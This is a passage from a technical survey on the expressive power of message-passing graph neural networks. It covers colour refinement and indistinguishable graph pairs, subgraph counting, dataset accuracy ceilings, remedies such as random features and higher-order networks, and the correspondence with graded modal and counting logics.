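A d-layer GCN is therefore constant on (d+1)-patterns, but when nodes have features, these patterns include slightly more information than the GCN uses. A one-layer GCN's output at v can change if a neighbour of v gains or loses an edge, but not if the feature of a node two hops away changes. The exact pattern for a d-layer GCN comes from running d rounds of colour refinement, starting from each node's feature and degree.

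The extra step comes only from the sender's degree. Geerts and colleagues show that dividing by the receiving node's degree alone, as plain averaging does, gives no advantage, because a node can count its own neighbours while it aggregates. With plain averaging, the centre of the path and the cycle node both get 1.

The GCN also falls behind because it applies the same weights to a node's own vector and to its neighbours' vectors. In a graph of two nodes joined by an edge, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), each node adds the same two vectors with the same scaling, so both get the same result for any weight matrix, although their initial features differ. Geerts and colleagues prove that a suitable weight p, below 1, on the node's own vector fixes this. Kipf and Welling had already suggested such a weight based on their experiments.

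Geerts and colleagues suggest that the head start may explain part of the GCN's practical success. They ran no experiments to test this. Any other message-passing network can get the same head start by taking node degree as an input feature.

### Messages that depend on both endpoints

In many architectures the message from u to v depends on both $h_u$ and $h_v$. The theorem still holds. When v and w have the same t-pattern, they have the same vector after t−1 layers, and their neighbours pair off as before, so paired neighbours send the same message. Geerts and colleagues proved this version and concluded that messages depending on both vectors give the same power to distinguish nodes as messages depending only on the sender's.

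That leaves open whether two-sided messages let a network compute more. Grohe and Rosenbluth (2024) found in *Are Targeted Messages More Effective?* that the answer depends on whether a single network must work for graphs of every size.

If each graph size can have its own network, one-sided networks can compute every yes-or-no property of nodes that two-sided networks can. If the two-sided networks have bounded depth and their size grows only polynomially with the graph, the one-sided networks can meet both conditions too. Grohe and Rosenbluth proved this by way of logic and know of no direct construction. Their proof covers only undirected graphs.

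For a single fixed network with sum aggregation, two-sided messages add power. An example is the property "has a neighbour of larger degree", which a two-sided network needs two layers to compute. In the first layer, every node counts its neighbours. In the second, u sends v the message 1 if u has the larger degree and 0 otherwise, and v checks whether the sum is at least 1.

No one-sided network with sum aggregation and ReLU can do this on graphs of every size. Grohe and Rosenbluth prove it with complete bipartite graphs, which have two groups of m and n nodes, with every node in one group joined to every node in the other. A node in the group of m has degree n and its neighbours have degree m, so the correct answer for it is "yes" exactly when m is larger than n. All nodes in a group have the same vector, so the network's output for the group is a function of m and n. When m is n−1 or n+1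 and n is large, this function stays extremely close to a polynomial of a special form, which either is constant or has a leading term that determines its sign. The network therefore gives the same answer for m = n−1 and m = n+1 once n is large enough, and one of those answers is wrong.

This is consistent with the upper bound, because a node's 2-pattern contains its own degree and its neighbours' degrees, and so determines the answer for both kinds of network. The one-sided network fails only because a single set of weights has to compare arbitrarily large degrees.

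When all layers use the maximum, or all use the mean, one-sided networks can compute everything that two-sided ones can. The proof that one-sided networks cannot decide the degree property covers ReLU and the logistic function, but Grohe and Rosenbluth note that a one-sided network with a square-root activation can decide it. The proven advantage of two-sided networks is thus for sum aggregation with common activations, on tasks that compare a node with its neighbours across graphs of widely varying size. Changing the message type cannot separate two nodes that have the same d-pattern.

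Grohe and Rosenbluth report a common view that two-sided networks work better in practice, and say it matches their own experience. But the explicit comparison they cite, by Tailor and colleagues in 2022, found that a new one-sided design performed as well as two-sided ones.

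## Showing that two nodes or graphs cannot be told apart

Because a network's output depends only on the pattern, a single pair of inputs can prove a task impossible. For a node-level task, the pair is two nodes with equal d-patterns and different correct answers. Any d-layer network gets at least one of them wrong. For a graph-level task, the pair is two graphs with different correct answers and equal pattern histograms, meaning that every d-pattern occurs equally often in both. The readout then receives the same multiset of final vectors from both graphs. Also reading out earlier layers does not help, because a node's d-pattern contains its patterns at all smaller depths.

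The pair also gives a lower bound on the error. If the two inputs have different correct answers to a yes-or-no question, the network gets at most one right. If the correct answers are numbers, its output is off by at least half their difference on at least one of the inputs.

Some pairs agree at every depth, and one can prove this without running colour refinement. The proof sorts the nodes of both graphs into groups so that nodes in the same group have the same feature and the same number of neighbours in each group. Nodes in the same group then have the same pattern at every depth. They start with the same 0-pattern, and if the nodes within every group share a t-pattern, then nodes in the same group have neighbours with matching multisets of t-patterns, so they share a (t+1)-pattern too. If each group also has as many nodes in one graph as in the other, the graphs' histograms agree at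 every depth. Any grouping that meets the two conditions on features and neighbours works, even if colour refinement would find a different one.

### Three pairs

For the earlier example of a triangle beside a 4-cycle, with equal features, a single group is enough, so any message-passing network gives all seven nodes the same output. If the task is to decide whether each node lies in a triangle, the network gets at most four nodes right, because three do and four do not. The same graph shows that these networks cannot compute the length of the shortest cycle through a node or the number of nodes in its connected component.

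For graph-level tasks, compare a 6-cycle with two separate triangles. Zhang and Li (2021), in *Nested Graph Neural Networks*, use this pair as their main example. Both graphs have six nodes, each with two neighbours, so both histograms contain one pattern six times. The pair therefore settles several questions together:

| Property | 6-cycle | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | yes | no |
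| Number of triangles | 0 | 2 |
| Shortest cycle | 6 | 3 |
| Longest cycle | 6 | 3 |

Any network that estimates the number of triangles is off by at least 1 on one of the two graphs. With a hundred copies of each, it is off by at least 100. The argument applies to any two graphs of the same size in which every node has the same degree. *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) concludes that, without node features, message passing cannot determine the number of connected components.

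Nothing here depends on the graph being disconnected or on all degrees being equal. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) gives two real molecules, decalin and bicyclopentyl, as an example. Decalin consists of two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl of two five-membered rings with a bond between them. Three groups cover the ten carbon atoms of either molecule:

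| Group | Atoms in each molecule | Neighbours of each atom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | one in A, two in B |
| B | 4 | one in A, one in C |
| C | 4 | one in B, one in C |

The usual chemical features do not distinguish the molecules. In both, every atom is carbon, every bond is single, and the A atoms carry one hydrogen while the others carry two. A ring-membership flag does not help either, because all ten atoms in each molecule are in rings. A feature giving the size of the ring would distinguish them. Without one, no message-passing network can determine whether a molecule contains a six-membered ring, or whether breaking one bond can split it in two.

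In the remaining case, the network has too few layers to tell the nodes apart. Take a path of d+2 nodes, all with feature 0, and a second copy in which the last node has feature 1. The first nodes of the two paths have identical d-hop neighbourhoods, so their d-patterns agree and no d-layer network can separate them. A network with d+1 layers can. However, no fixed depth is enough to decide whether a node is connected by a path to any node with feature 1, because we can repeat the construction for each d.

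Extra layers help only if the two nodes have different stable colours. Otherwise the network needs other inputs or a different architecture.

Node features often break these ties, but not always. Suppose the nodes of the 6-cycle have the features a, b, c, a, b, c in order, and each triangle has one node with each feature. In both graphs, every node then has one neighbour with each of the other two features, so the histograms are still identical.

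### Which subgraphs a network can count

In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways of counting how often a small graph, or motif, appears in a larger one. A subgraph copy has all the motif's edges and may have extra edges among its nodes, while an induced copy must have exactly the motif's edges. A triangle therefore contains three subgraph copies of the three-node path but no induced copies.

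Message-passing networks cannot count the induced copies of any connected motif with three or more nodes. For each such motif, Chen and colleagues construct two graphs that contain different numbers of induced copies but that no message-passing network can tell apart. For the three-node path, one such pair is the 6-cycle, which has six induced copies, and two disjoint triangles, which have none.

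Message-passing networks can count slightly more patterns when the task is to count subgraph copies. A star with k leaves, for k of at least 2, occurs once for every choice of k neighbours of a node, so its count is the sum of $\binom{\deg v}{k}$ over all nodes. One layer computes the degrees, and a sum readout adds up the binomial coefficients. Chen and colleagues show that networks can also count stars whose nodes and edges carry prescribed features. They cite a result of Arvind and colleagues that, without features, colour refinement can count only stars and pairs of disjoint edges. It cannot count the four-node path, since the 6-cycle contains six copies and the two triangles contain none. Chen and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Garg and colleagues, which shows that networks cannot determine the diameter, the radius, the total number of cycles or the presence of a clique of given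 size (a set of nodes all joined to one another).

Counting homomorphisms instead of copies gives a precise description of what message passing can still detect. A homomorphism maps the nodes of one graph to the nodes of another so that neighbours go to neighbours. It may send two nodes to the same node, so it can fold a path back on itself. Dell, Grohe and Rattan proved in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (2018) that two graphs have equal histograms at every depth if and only if every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both. Dvořák had found the same theorem earlier using logic.

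One direction of the theorem is a short calculation. Let T be a tree with a chosen root, and let $T_1, \dots, T_r$ be the subtrees hanging below the root. The number of homomorphisms that send the root to v is

$$\hom(T, v) = \prod_{i=1}^{r} \sum_{u \in N(v)} \hom(T_i, u),$$

where a tree with a single node has exactly one. Each level of T uses up one round, so the d-pattern of v determines the count for every tree of depth up to d. Summing over v gives the count for the whole graph, which the histogram therefore determines. The converse takes more work. *Dvořák–Dell–Grohe–Rattan theorem via an asymptotic argument* (2025) gives a short proof that, whenever two histograms differ, finds a tree whose count differs.

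A tree with k edges has 6 · 2^k homomorphisms into either the 6-cycle or the two triangles, because the root can go to any of six nodes and each further node then has two choices. The four-node path therefore has 48 into each graph. In the 6-cycle, 12 of these use four different nodes, which gives the six copies counted above, each read in two directions. In the two triangles, all 48 repeat a node. The neighbourhood pattern determines the total but not how many of the maps repeat a node.

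### How often real data runs into the limit

Chen and colleagues note that colour refinement separates almost all pairs of graphs. It also separates any two different trees. In practice, its failures matter only if a dataset contains graphs that it cannot separate but that have different correct answers. This is easy to check by colouring all the graphs together to a given depth, grouping those with equal histograms, and predicting the most common answer in each group. The resulting accuracy is the best that any message-passing network of that depth can reach on the dataset.

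Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, checked eleven standard graph-classification datasets for graphs that 1-WL cannot tell apart. After one round with the supplied node labels, eight of the datasets had no merged graphs, not counting exact duplicates. The worst was MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, where one round singled out 32% of the distinct graphs, two rounds 93% and three rounds 96%. Most of the molecules merged after one round belong to the same class, so the best possible accuracy at that depth was still 95.7%.

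The table gives Zopf's upper bounds on accuracy, in per cent, for five molecule and protein datasets, with and without node labels. After zero rounds of message passing, the network can use only the multiset of node labels, or only the number of nodes if there are no labels.

| Dataset | Labels, 0 rounds | Labels, 1 round | Labels, 3 rounds | No labels, 0 rounds | No labels, 1 round | No labels, 3 rounds |
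|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 81.3 | 100 | 100 | 38.5 | 98.8 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 93.1 | 95.7 | 100 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 96.8 |
| NCI1 | 91.3 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 63.7 | 85.2 | 99.4 |
| NCI109 | 91.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 63.5 | 85.5 | 99.3 |
| PROTEINS | 91.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 73.2 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

Atom-type labels help about as much as one extra round here. Some of the remaining gap is not due to message passing, since two different molecules can become the same graph once the atom types are removed. Similarly, the accuracy ceiling on IMDB-M, a set of film-collaboration graphs, is only 63.3%, even though colour refinement separates all its distinct graphs. Only 19% of the graphs are unique, and no deterministic method can correctly classify every copy of a graph when the copies have different class labels.

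More recent work on molecules found a similar result. *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output* (2026) coloured the 232,191 molecules of the MOSES collection, using elements and bond types, and each molecule fell into its own class. However, a complete search of graphs with at most seven atoms found six pairs of different molecules that colour refinement cannot tell apart.

Zopf's results are not enough to support the conclusion that more expressive networks are unnecessary for good performance. If every graph has its own histogram, some function of the histogram fits all the labels, but that function could be a lookup table that fails on new graphs. Even if the histogram happens to determine the number of six-membered rings throughout one dataset, a network would still have to learn that number from indirect evidence. In Zopf's own training runs, something other than the one-round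 ceiling limited the fit. On NCI109, where that ceiling is 99.7%, a single GCN layer fitted only 76.9% of the data and a single GIN layer 88.1%. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, many node-classification tasks are limited more by lack of data, or by node vectors that become more alike with depth, than by expressiveness, but expressiveness does limit the prediction of molecular properties that depend on counting rings.

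For single nodes in large graphs, merging is much more common. Biondi and colleagues computed stable colourings from structure alone, with no node features. The number of colours as a share of the number of nodes was:

| Graph | Colours per 100 nodes |
|---|---|
| Reddit | 93 |
| Yelp | 92 |
| Flickr | 91 |
| Twitter | 87 |
| LiveJournal | 80 |
| Hollywood actors | 53 |
| Four web graphs | 26 to 40 |
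| Three graphs with 34 to 48 billion edges | 39 to 46 |

With 93 colours per 100 nodes, between 7 and 14 nodes in every hundred share their colour with another node. With 30 colours, at least 70 do. The colour counts for the three largest graphs may be too high, because the batched method can leave more colours than necessary.

These numbers are for unlimited depth, so a network with two or three layers merges more nodes. But the colouring uses only outgoing edges, and a network that also aggregates along incoming links could separate more web pages. Real node features would separate still more. Some merging is also harmless. If two nodes have the same neighbours and the same features, swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so no method that ignores node order can or should treat them differently. The counts do not show how many of the merged nodes are of this kind.

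### Remedies and what they cost

Every remedy makes the output depend on something richer than the d-pattern. The simplest ones change the node features and leave the network alone.

Giving each node a different number as an identifier makes repeated copies of a node recognisable in the unfolding tree. The d-pattern then determines the whole d-hop neighbourhood, except for edges between two nodes at distance exactly d. A triangle, for example, shows up as a three-step walk that returns to its starting number. The extra computation time is negligible, but renumbering the same graph can change the network's output, so the network has to learn to ignore the numbering. *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (2026) also notes that two graphs numbered 1 to N cannot be merged into one without renumbering, whereas graphs with independent random numbers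 can be merged as they are.

*Random features.* Independent random numbers drawn from a continuous range are almost surely all different, so they serve the same purpose. Order-independence then holds only on average over the draws, and any single draw is noisy. To see how noisy, suppose each node gets a random +1 or −1, then replaces its number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers three times, and the result at v is multiplied by v's original number. Contributions from walks that end elsewhere average to zero, so the expected value is the number of three-step walks from v back to v, which is twice the number of triangles at v. This is 2 for a triangle node and 0 for a node of the 6-cycle. But the standard deviation is about 4.2 in the triangle and 4.7 in the 6-cycle, so one draw barely distinguishes them. Averaging over about a hundred draws, or over a hundred random numbers per node,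 brings it below 0.5.

Ties can also survive when there are only a few possible random values, as the a, b, c colouring of the 6-cycle showed. How easily this happens depends on the graphs. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) constructs pairs of cycle collections that colour refinement can tell apart under every colouring, unless all nodes in both collections have the same colour. *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes drawing new random features in every pass over the training data, which keeps a network from memorising particular values.

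*Positional encodings* are features that describe where a node sits in the graph. A common choice uses the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix with the degrees on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. Its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 for the 6-cycle and 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 for two triangles, so they distinguish this pair. The number of zeros is the number of connected components. An eigenvector and its negative are equally valid, and a repeated eigenvalue allows infinitely many choices of eigenvectors, so the same graph can be given different features. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists designs that remove this ambiguity. Computing all the eigenvectors takes time of order n³, which is too slow for very large graphs, and some pairs of different graphs have the same eigenvalues.

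A preprocessing step can attach subgraph counts to each node, such as the number of triangles, or of rings of each size, that contain it. These counts are deterministic and do not depend on node order. However, the designer has to choose the motifs in advance, and the counts miss any important motif left off the list. Counting large motifs is also slow, and Zopf could not do it for several of the eleven datasets. Motif counts should supplement message passing rather than replace it. On NCI1 they singled out 17% of the distinct molecules, while one round of colour refinement with labels singled out 94%.

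*Marked copies and subgraphs.* Another approach changes one node's colour, a step that *Graph Representation Learning with Individualization and Refinement* (2022) calls individualisation, and then refines again. If one node is marked in the 6-cycle and one in the two triangles, then after one round each graph has the marked node, its two neighbours and three others, so the colour counts still agree. After the second round the counts differ, because the marked node's neighbours are adjacent to each other in the triangle but not in the 6-cycle. To keep the result independent of node order, the network processes n copies of the graph, each with a different node marked, and combines the results. This multiplies the running time by n.

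Zhang and Li reduce the computation by extracting only the h-hop neighbourhood of each node. An ordinary network runs on each piece, and the pooled result becomes that node's vector. With h = 1, a node in a triangle gets the whole triangle and a node in a 6-cycle gets a three-node path, so one layer plus pooling distinguishes them. If the pieces have bounded size, running time increases only by a constant factor. Zhang and Li prove that pieces of radius about half of log n / log(r−1) are enough to distinguish almost all pairs of n-node graphs in which every node has degree r, provided r is at least 3 and small compared with n. For 1,000 nodes of degree 3, that radius is about five hops.

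*On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2025) shows that k-hop pieces cannot separate two cycles of length 2k+2 from one of length 4k+4. With k = 1, for example, they cannot separate two 4-cycles from an 8-cycle, where every piece is an open path. The paper also proves that the method separates all connected graphs without cycles longer than 2k+1, under an additional technical condition when k is 2 or more. The method therefore suits molecules, whose rings are mostly small, but works poorly for dense graphs, where a piece may contain nearly the whole graph. *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) reports that, even with whole graphs as pieces, networks of this family cannot count, at each node, cycles of more than four nodes or paths of more than three.

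Higher-order networks store a vector for every ordered k-tuple of nodes, or for every set of k nodes. The starting vector records which nodes of the tuple are adjacent, so with k = 3 the triangles are part of the input. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding colouring, k-WL, can count every motif with up to k nodes before its first round. Using pairs separates no more graphs than using single nodes, so the first improvement comes at k = 3. Dell and colleagues extended their theorem from trees to graphs of bounded tree width, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. It follows that 3-WL determines the number of homomorphisms from every cycle. However, Fürer showed with the help of a computer that 3-WL does not determine how many 8-cycles a graph contains.

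On a graph with 1,000 nodes, 3-WL has to colour a billion triples. Morris, Rattan and Mutzel (2019), in *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse*, point out that in k-WL each k-tuple has k · n neighbours however few edges the graph has, and that the colours may encode the entire graph after a couple of rounds, which can lead to overfitting. Their variant replaces a node of the tuple only by one of its own neighbours, which makes it much faster on sparse graphs. An equivalent form of 3-WL stores a vector for each pair instead of each triple, a million for the 1,000-node graph, but each round still takes time of order n³.

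For every fixed k, there are different graphs that k-WL cannot tell apart. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* (Yang, 2026) gives a well-known example for 3-WL, the Shrikhande graph and the 4 × 4 rook's graph. Both have 16 nodes of degree 6, but the rook's graph contains eight groups of four mutually adjacent nodes and the Shrikhande graph contains none. Yang separates them by running 3-WL on the edges instead of the nodes. This version separated 359 of the 400 pairs in BREC, a benchmark of graphs that are hard to distinguish, but it requires a state for every pair of edges.

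Greater expressive power can improve results on real tasks. In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, a hierarchical network on sets of up to three nodes cut the average error by 54% over twelve molecular regression tasks, but only slightly improved graph classification. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) found that test error was lowest at moderate expressive power and that the most expressive models overfit. A more complex architecture is also not necessarily more expressive. Ito and colleagues prove that networks that process random walks, without added positional features, match message passing only if the walks cover the whole graph, and are strictly weaker otherwise.

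## Deciding whether a node property can be computed in d layers

If two nodes have the same d-pattern but different correct answers, no d-layer network can compute the property. To prove that some network does compute a property correctly on every graph, one can instead write the property in graded modal logic, a small formal language for statements about a node. Any property written in this language can be translated step by step into a network, and the form of the statement shows how many layers are enough.

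### Graded modal logic

A formula is a statement that is true or false at each node. There are four ways to make one:

- A colour, such as "red", is a formula. It is true at the red nodes.
- If φ is a formula, so is "not φ".
- If φ and ψ are formulas, so is "φ and ψ".
- If φ is a formula and k is a positive whole number, "at least k neighbours satisfy φ" is a formula, written $\Diamond^{\ge k}\varphi$.

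Other useful phrases are combinations of these. "Every neighbour is red" is the negation of "at least one neighbour is not red". "Exactly three red neighbours" means at least three and not at least four. The logic has no way to refer back to a node mentioned earlier, compare two counts, or mention a node except as a neighbour, a neighbour's neighbour and so on.

The nesting depth of a formula is the largest number of "at least k neighbours" phrases that lie one inside another. The formula "red" has depth 0. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* gives an example of depth 1, in which a node has one given feature and at least two of its neighbours have another. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021) gives an example of depth 2, in which at most one of a node's neighbours has more than ten neighbours with the label P₁.

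### Why nesting depth matches the number of layers

Two nodes have the same d-pattern if and only if they satisfy the same formulas of nesting depth at most d. Grohe proves this by induction on d.

Suppose v and w have the same d-pattern. A formula of depth d combines colours and statements of the form "at least k neighbours satisfy ψ", where ψ has depth at most d−1. The nodes v and w have the same colour, and we can pair their neighbours so that each pair has equal (d−1)-patterns. By the induction hypothesis, paired neighbours agree on ψ, so v and w have the same number of neighbours satisfying ψ. Therefore v and w agree on the whole formula.

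For the converse, we can write each d-pattern as a formula of depth d. The 1-pattern of a red node with two blue neighbours and one red neighbour becomes "red, with exactly two blue neighbours, exactly one red neighbour and exactly three neighbours in total". For deeper patterns, formulas for the neighbours' (d−1)-patterns replace their colours. The clause giving the total rules out neighbours of any unlisted kind. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, found that an earlier published version of this construction left out such a clause and was therefore wrong.

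Graphs with at most n nodes and finitely many colours have finitely many d-patterns. A formula of depth d can therefore express any property that d layers can compute on these graphs, by joining the patterns that have the property with "or". Across graphs of all sizes there are infinitely many patterns, and no formula can list them all. It is therefore harder to decide whether one formula, or one network, works for every graph.

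### Turning a formula into a network

Take the property "at least two neighbours each have a red neighbour", or $\Diamond^{\ge 2}\Diamond^{\ge 1}\,\text{red}$, which has depth 2. Two layers compute it:

$$x_v = \min\big(1,\ \text{number of red neighbours of } v\big), \qquad y_v = \min\Big(1,\ \max\big(0,\ \textstyle\sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u - 1\big)\Big).$$

Here is the computation on a graph with the edges A–B, B–C, B–D, D–E and E–F, where A, C and F are red.

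| Node | Red neighbours | x | Sum of neighbours' x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only D has the property. Without the minimum in the first layer, A would wrongly get a "yes", because its only neighbour, B, has two red neighbours (A and C) and would send 2. ReLU layers can compute the minimum as ReLU(n) − ReLU(n−1), with the first layer storing both terms and the second subtracting them.

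One layer is not enough to compute the property. D and the middle node of a three-node path with no red nodes have equal 1-patterns, since each is non-red and has two non-red neighbours, but only D has the property.

The general recipe comes from *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020). Each part of the formula gets its own coordinate in the node vectors, set to 1 where that part is true and 0 where it is false. The network computes the values below and then clips them to the range from 0 to 1.

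| Formula | Value before clipping |
|---|---|
| φ and ψ | φ + ψ − 1 |
| not φ | 1 − φ |
| at least k neighbours satisfy φ | (sum of φ over the neighbours) − k + 1 |

The paper's main text gives the number of layers as the formula's nesting depth, but the proof uses one layer for every part of the formula, including each "and" and "not". If COMBINE may be a small neural network with several layers, it can compute each "and" and "not" without extra rounds of message passing, so d rounds are enough for a formula of depth d.

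A formula's depth is only an upper bound on the number of layers needed to compute the property it expresses. "Some neighbour has a neighbour" has depth 2, but in an undirected graph every neighbour of v has v as a neighbour, so the formula is equivalent to "has a neighbour", which has depth 1. Showing that a depth cannot be reduced requires a pair of nodes like the one above.

### The theorem for first-order properties

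First-order logic is much more expressive than graded modal logic. Its formulas use variables for nodes and can require that two nodes be adjacent or equal, that some node satisfy a condition, or that every node do so. For example, "x lies in a triangle" is first-order because it means that there are nodes y and z such that x, y and z are all adjacent to one another. A graded modal formula can follow edges from x to y and from y to z, but it cannot then require that z be adjacent to x.

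Barceló and colleagues proved that some message-passing network can compute a first-order property of nodes, on graphs of every size, if and only if graded modal logic can express the property. The recipe above proves the "if" part. The "only if" part uses Otto's theorem that if graded modal logic cannot express a first-order property, there are two finite graphs and a node in each such that the nodes have equal patterns at every depth but only one has the property. No choice of AGGREGATE or COMBINE lets a network distinguish these nodes, so no network can compute the property. For "lies in a triangle", a node of a triangle and a node of a 6-cycle form such a pair.

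If a d-layer network computes a property that some formula expresses, then a formula of depth d also expresses it. The proof replaces the graph with the tree of walks from v that never turn straight back, cut off after d steps. This leaves the d-pattern of v unchanged, so the network's answer and the formula's truth value stay the same. The tree has no nodes below level d, and the original formula counts only up to some fixed number, so a formula of depth d can describe everything in the tree that affects the answer.

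The theorem does not cover properties outside first-order logic, and networks can compute some of these. One example from Grohe is "v has twice as many neighbours labelled P₁ as neighbours labelled P₂". A sum network can count the P₁ neighbours (a) and the P₂ neighbours (b) and check whether a − 2b is 0. No formula of graded modal logic expresses this property. If K is at least as large as every number in a formula, the formula has the same value at the centre of a star with 2K leaves labelled P₁ and K labelled P₂ as at the centre of a star with one more P₁ leaf, but only the first centre has the property. Since a network computes the property, the theorem implies that it is not first-order either.

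A network can compute the parity of a node's number of neighbours, n, by counting them and then computing cos(πn), which is 1 when n is even and −1 when n is odd. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) proves that a sum network can compute a parity query if COMBINE may be any continuous function, but not if COMBINE is a ReLU network.

For sum aggregation with bounded activation functions, Benedikt and colleagues found a logic that matches the networks exactly, without the restriction to first-order properties. According to *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, this logic extends modal logic with Presburger quantifiers, which allow arithmetic on the numbers of neighbours of different kinds. Monadic second-order logic (MSO) extends first-order logic by letting formulas quantify over sets of nodes. Schönherr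 and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, use an earlier result that any MSO property a network can compute is already first-order.

### What a global readout adds

With a global readout in every layer, a network can also decide properties that depend on distant nodes. Consider "v is red, and some node that is not a neighbour of v has at least two blue neighbours". In the first layer, every node checks whether it has at least two blue neighbours. In the second, the readout counts all nodes that passed the check, and the ordinary aggregation counts those next to v. The answer is "yes" if v is red and the first count exceeds the second. (The node v counts as a non-neighbour of itself.)

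This formula belongs to C², the two-variable counting logic, whose formulas may reuse their variables. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with readout can compute every C² property. They also proved that one readout in the last layer is enough, although a network with only that readout is much more complicated. They left open whether C² contains every first-order property that networks with readout can compute.

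Networks with global readout can compute some properties that the logic C² cannot express. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) gives the example of a directed graph being a strict linear order, which means that its nodes can be ranked so that each one has an edge to every node ranked above it and to no other. A three-layer network can decide this property, but the one in the paper needs specially designed functions, including powers of 10. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* shows that sums are enough, because a graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has $\binom{n}{2}$ edges and $\binom{n}{3}$ two-step walks. For example, a strict linear order on three nodes has three edges and one two-step walk, while a directed triangle has three edges and three two-step walks. Both papers extend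 the result to undirected graphs by encoding the direction of each edge in the colours of extra nodes.

The linear orders have nodes of very high degree. If every degree is below a fixed bound, as in molecules or road networks, the first-order properties that networks with readout can compute are exactly those expressible in graded modal logic extended with "at least k nodes in the graph satisfy φ". The same is true on all graphs if AGGREGATE counts repeated messages only up to a fixed number, whatever the readout does. For sum aggregation and sum readout on unrestricted graphs, the logic that exactly describes these properties is unknown.

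Barceló and colleagues also tested whether training produces these networks. For "v is red and the graph contains a blue node", one layer with readout reached 100% accuracy on both path graphs and random graphs. Seven layers without readout reached about 89% on paths and 96 to 97% on random graphs, where distances are shorter. Only about 20% of the nodes had the property, so answering "no" everywhere would score about 80%. Networks with a readout in every layer perfectly learned a C² property with a single condition on non-neighbours, but not the harder properties with two or three nested conditions. On the hardest, three layers with readout classified only 82% of the training nodes correctly. On a protein-interaction benchmark, the F1 score was 95.4 with the readout and 97.5 without it.

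### Results for max, mean and bounded aggregation

Bounded aggregation gives the closest match between layers and formulas. An aggregation is k-bounded if repeats of a vector beyond the k-th make no difference. The maximum is 1-bounded, and adding up only the k largest values in each coordinate is k-bounded. Cuenca Grau and colleagues prove that every network with L layers and k-bounded aggregation is equivalent to a graded modal formula of depth L with no counting threshold above k. This holds for graphs of every size, without assuming that the property is first-order. Conversely, every such formula can be computed by some network with bounded aggregation. Cuenca Grau and colleagues also designed networks that aggregate separately over neighbours and non-neighbours, and with bounded aggregation these match C² exactly.

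For max aggregation, k is 1, which leaves ordinary modal logic, with "some neighbour" and "every neighbour" but no counting. Mean aggregation corresponds to ratio modal logic when each graph size may have its own network. Its formulas can require that at least, or more than, a given fraction of the neighbours satisfy φ. Schönherr and Lutz compared the three aggregations:

| Aggregation | A separate network for each graph size | One network for all sizes, MSO properties only |
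|---|---|---|
| Sum | graded modal logic | graded modal logic |
| Max | modal logic | modal logic |
| Mean | ratio modal logic | modal logic |
| Mean, with continuous COMBINE and a threshold for the final answer | ratio modal logic | alternation-free modal logic |

The last row describes most practical networks. Alternation-free formulas cannot mix "some neighbour" with "every neighbour", so a single mean network of this kind cannot express "some neighbour has only red neighbours". The fraction of neighbours that are not red can be arbitrarily close to zero, and a continuous function cannot map zero to a clear "yes" and every positive fraction to a clear "no". This obstacle disappears if COMBINE can be discontinuous or if the final classification can be more than a threshold.

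The running example, "at least two neighbours each have a red neighbour", requires counting to two, so of these three aggregators only sum can compute it on graphs of all sizes.

### Networks that grow with the graph, and networks that keep running

Using larger networks for larger graphs is another way to go beyond graded modal logic. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2024) studies families with one network for each number of nodes n. The number of layers and the depth of the neural networks inside each layer must stay below a fixed bound. The weight of each network, defined as its number of units plus the sum of the absolute values of its parameters, may grow at most polynomially with n. The activation functions must be easy to approximate by piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients. ReLU, the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent qualify,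 but the square and the sine do not.

These families compute exactly the properties definable in a guarded first-order logic with counting and built-in relations. "Guarded" means that formulas can move only from a node to its neighbours. Unlike in graded modal logic, counts are numbers that formulas can add and compare, so the logic can express "twice as many P₁ as P₂". The built-in relations are arbitrary tables of facts about whole numbers, and they correspond to the freedom to choose a new network for each n. Every such property therefore belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by Boolean circuits of bounded depth and polynomial size with gates that test whether at least t inputs are 1.

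With random initial features and a global readout, networks can compute everything in TC⁰ if they need only be correct with probability at least 3/4. The random numbers almost always order the nodes, and the counting logic can express everything in TC⁰ on ordered graphs. Grohe proved that the guarded logic, without built-in relations, can express whatever a single network with rational weights and piecewise linear activations computes. Such networks compute strictly more than graded modal logic can express and strictly less than the guarded logic can.

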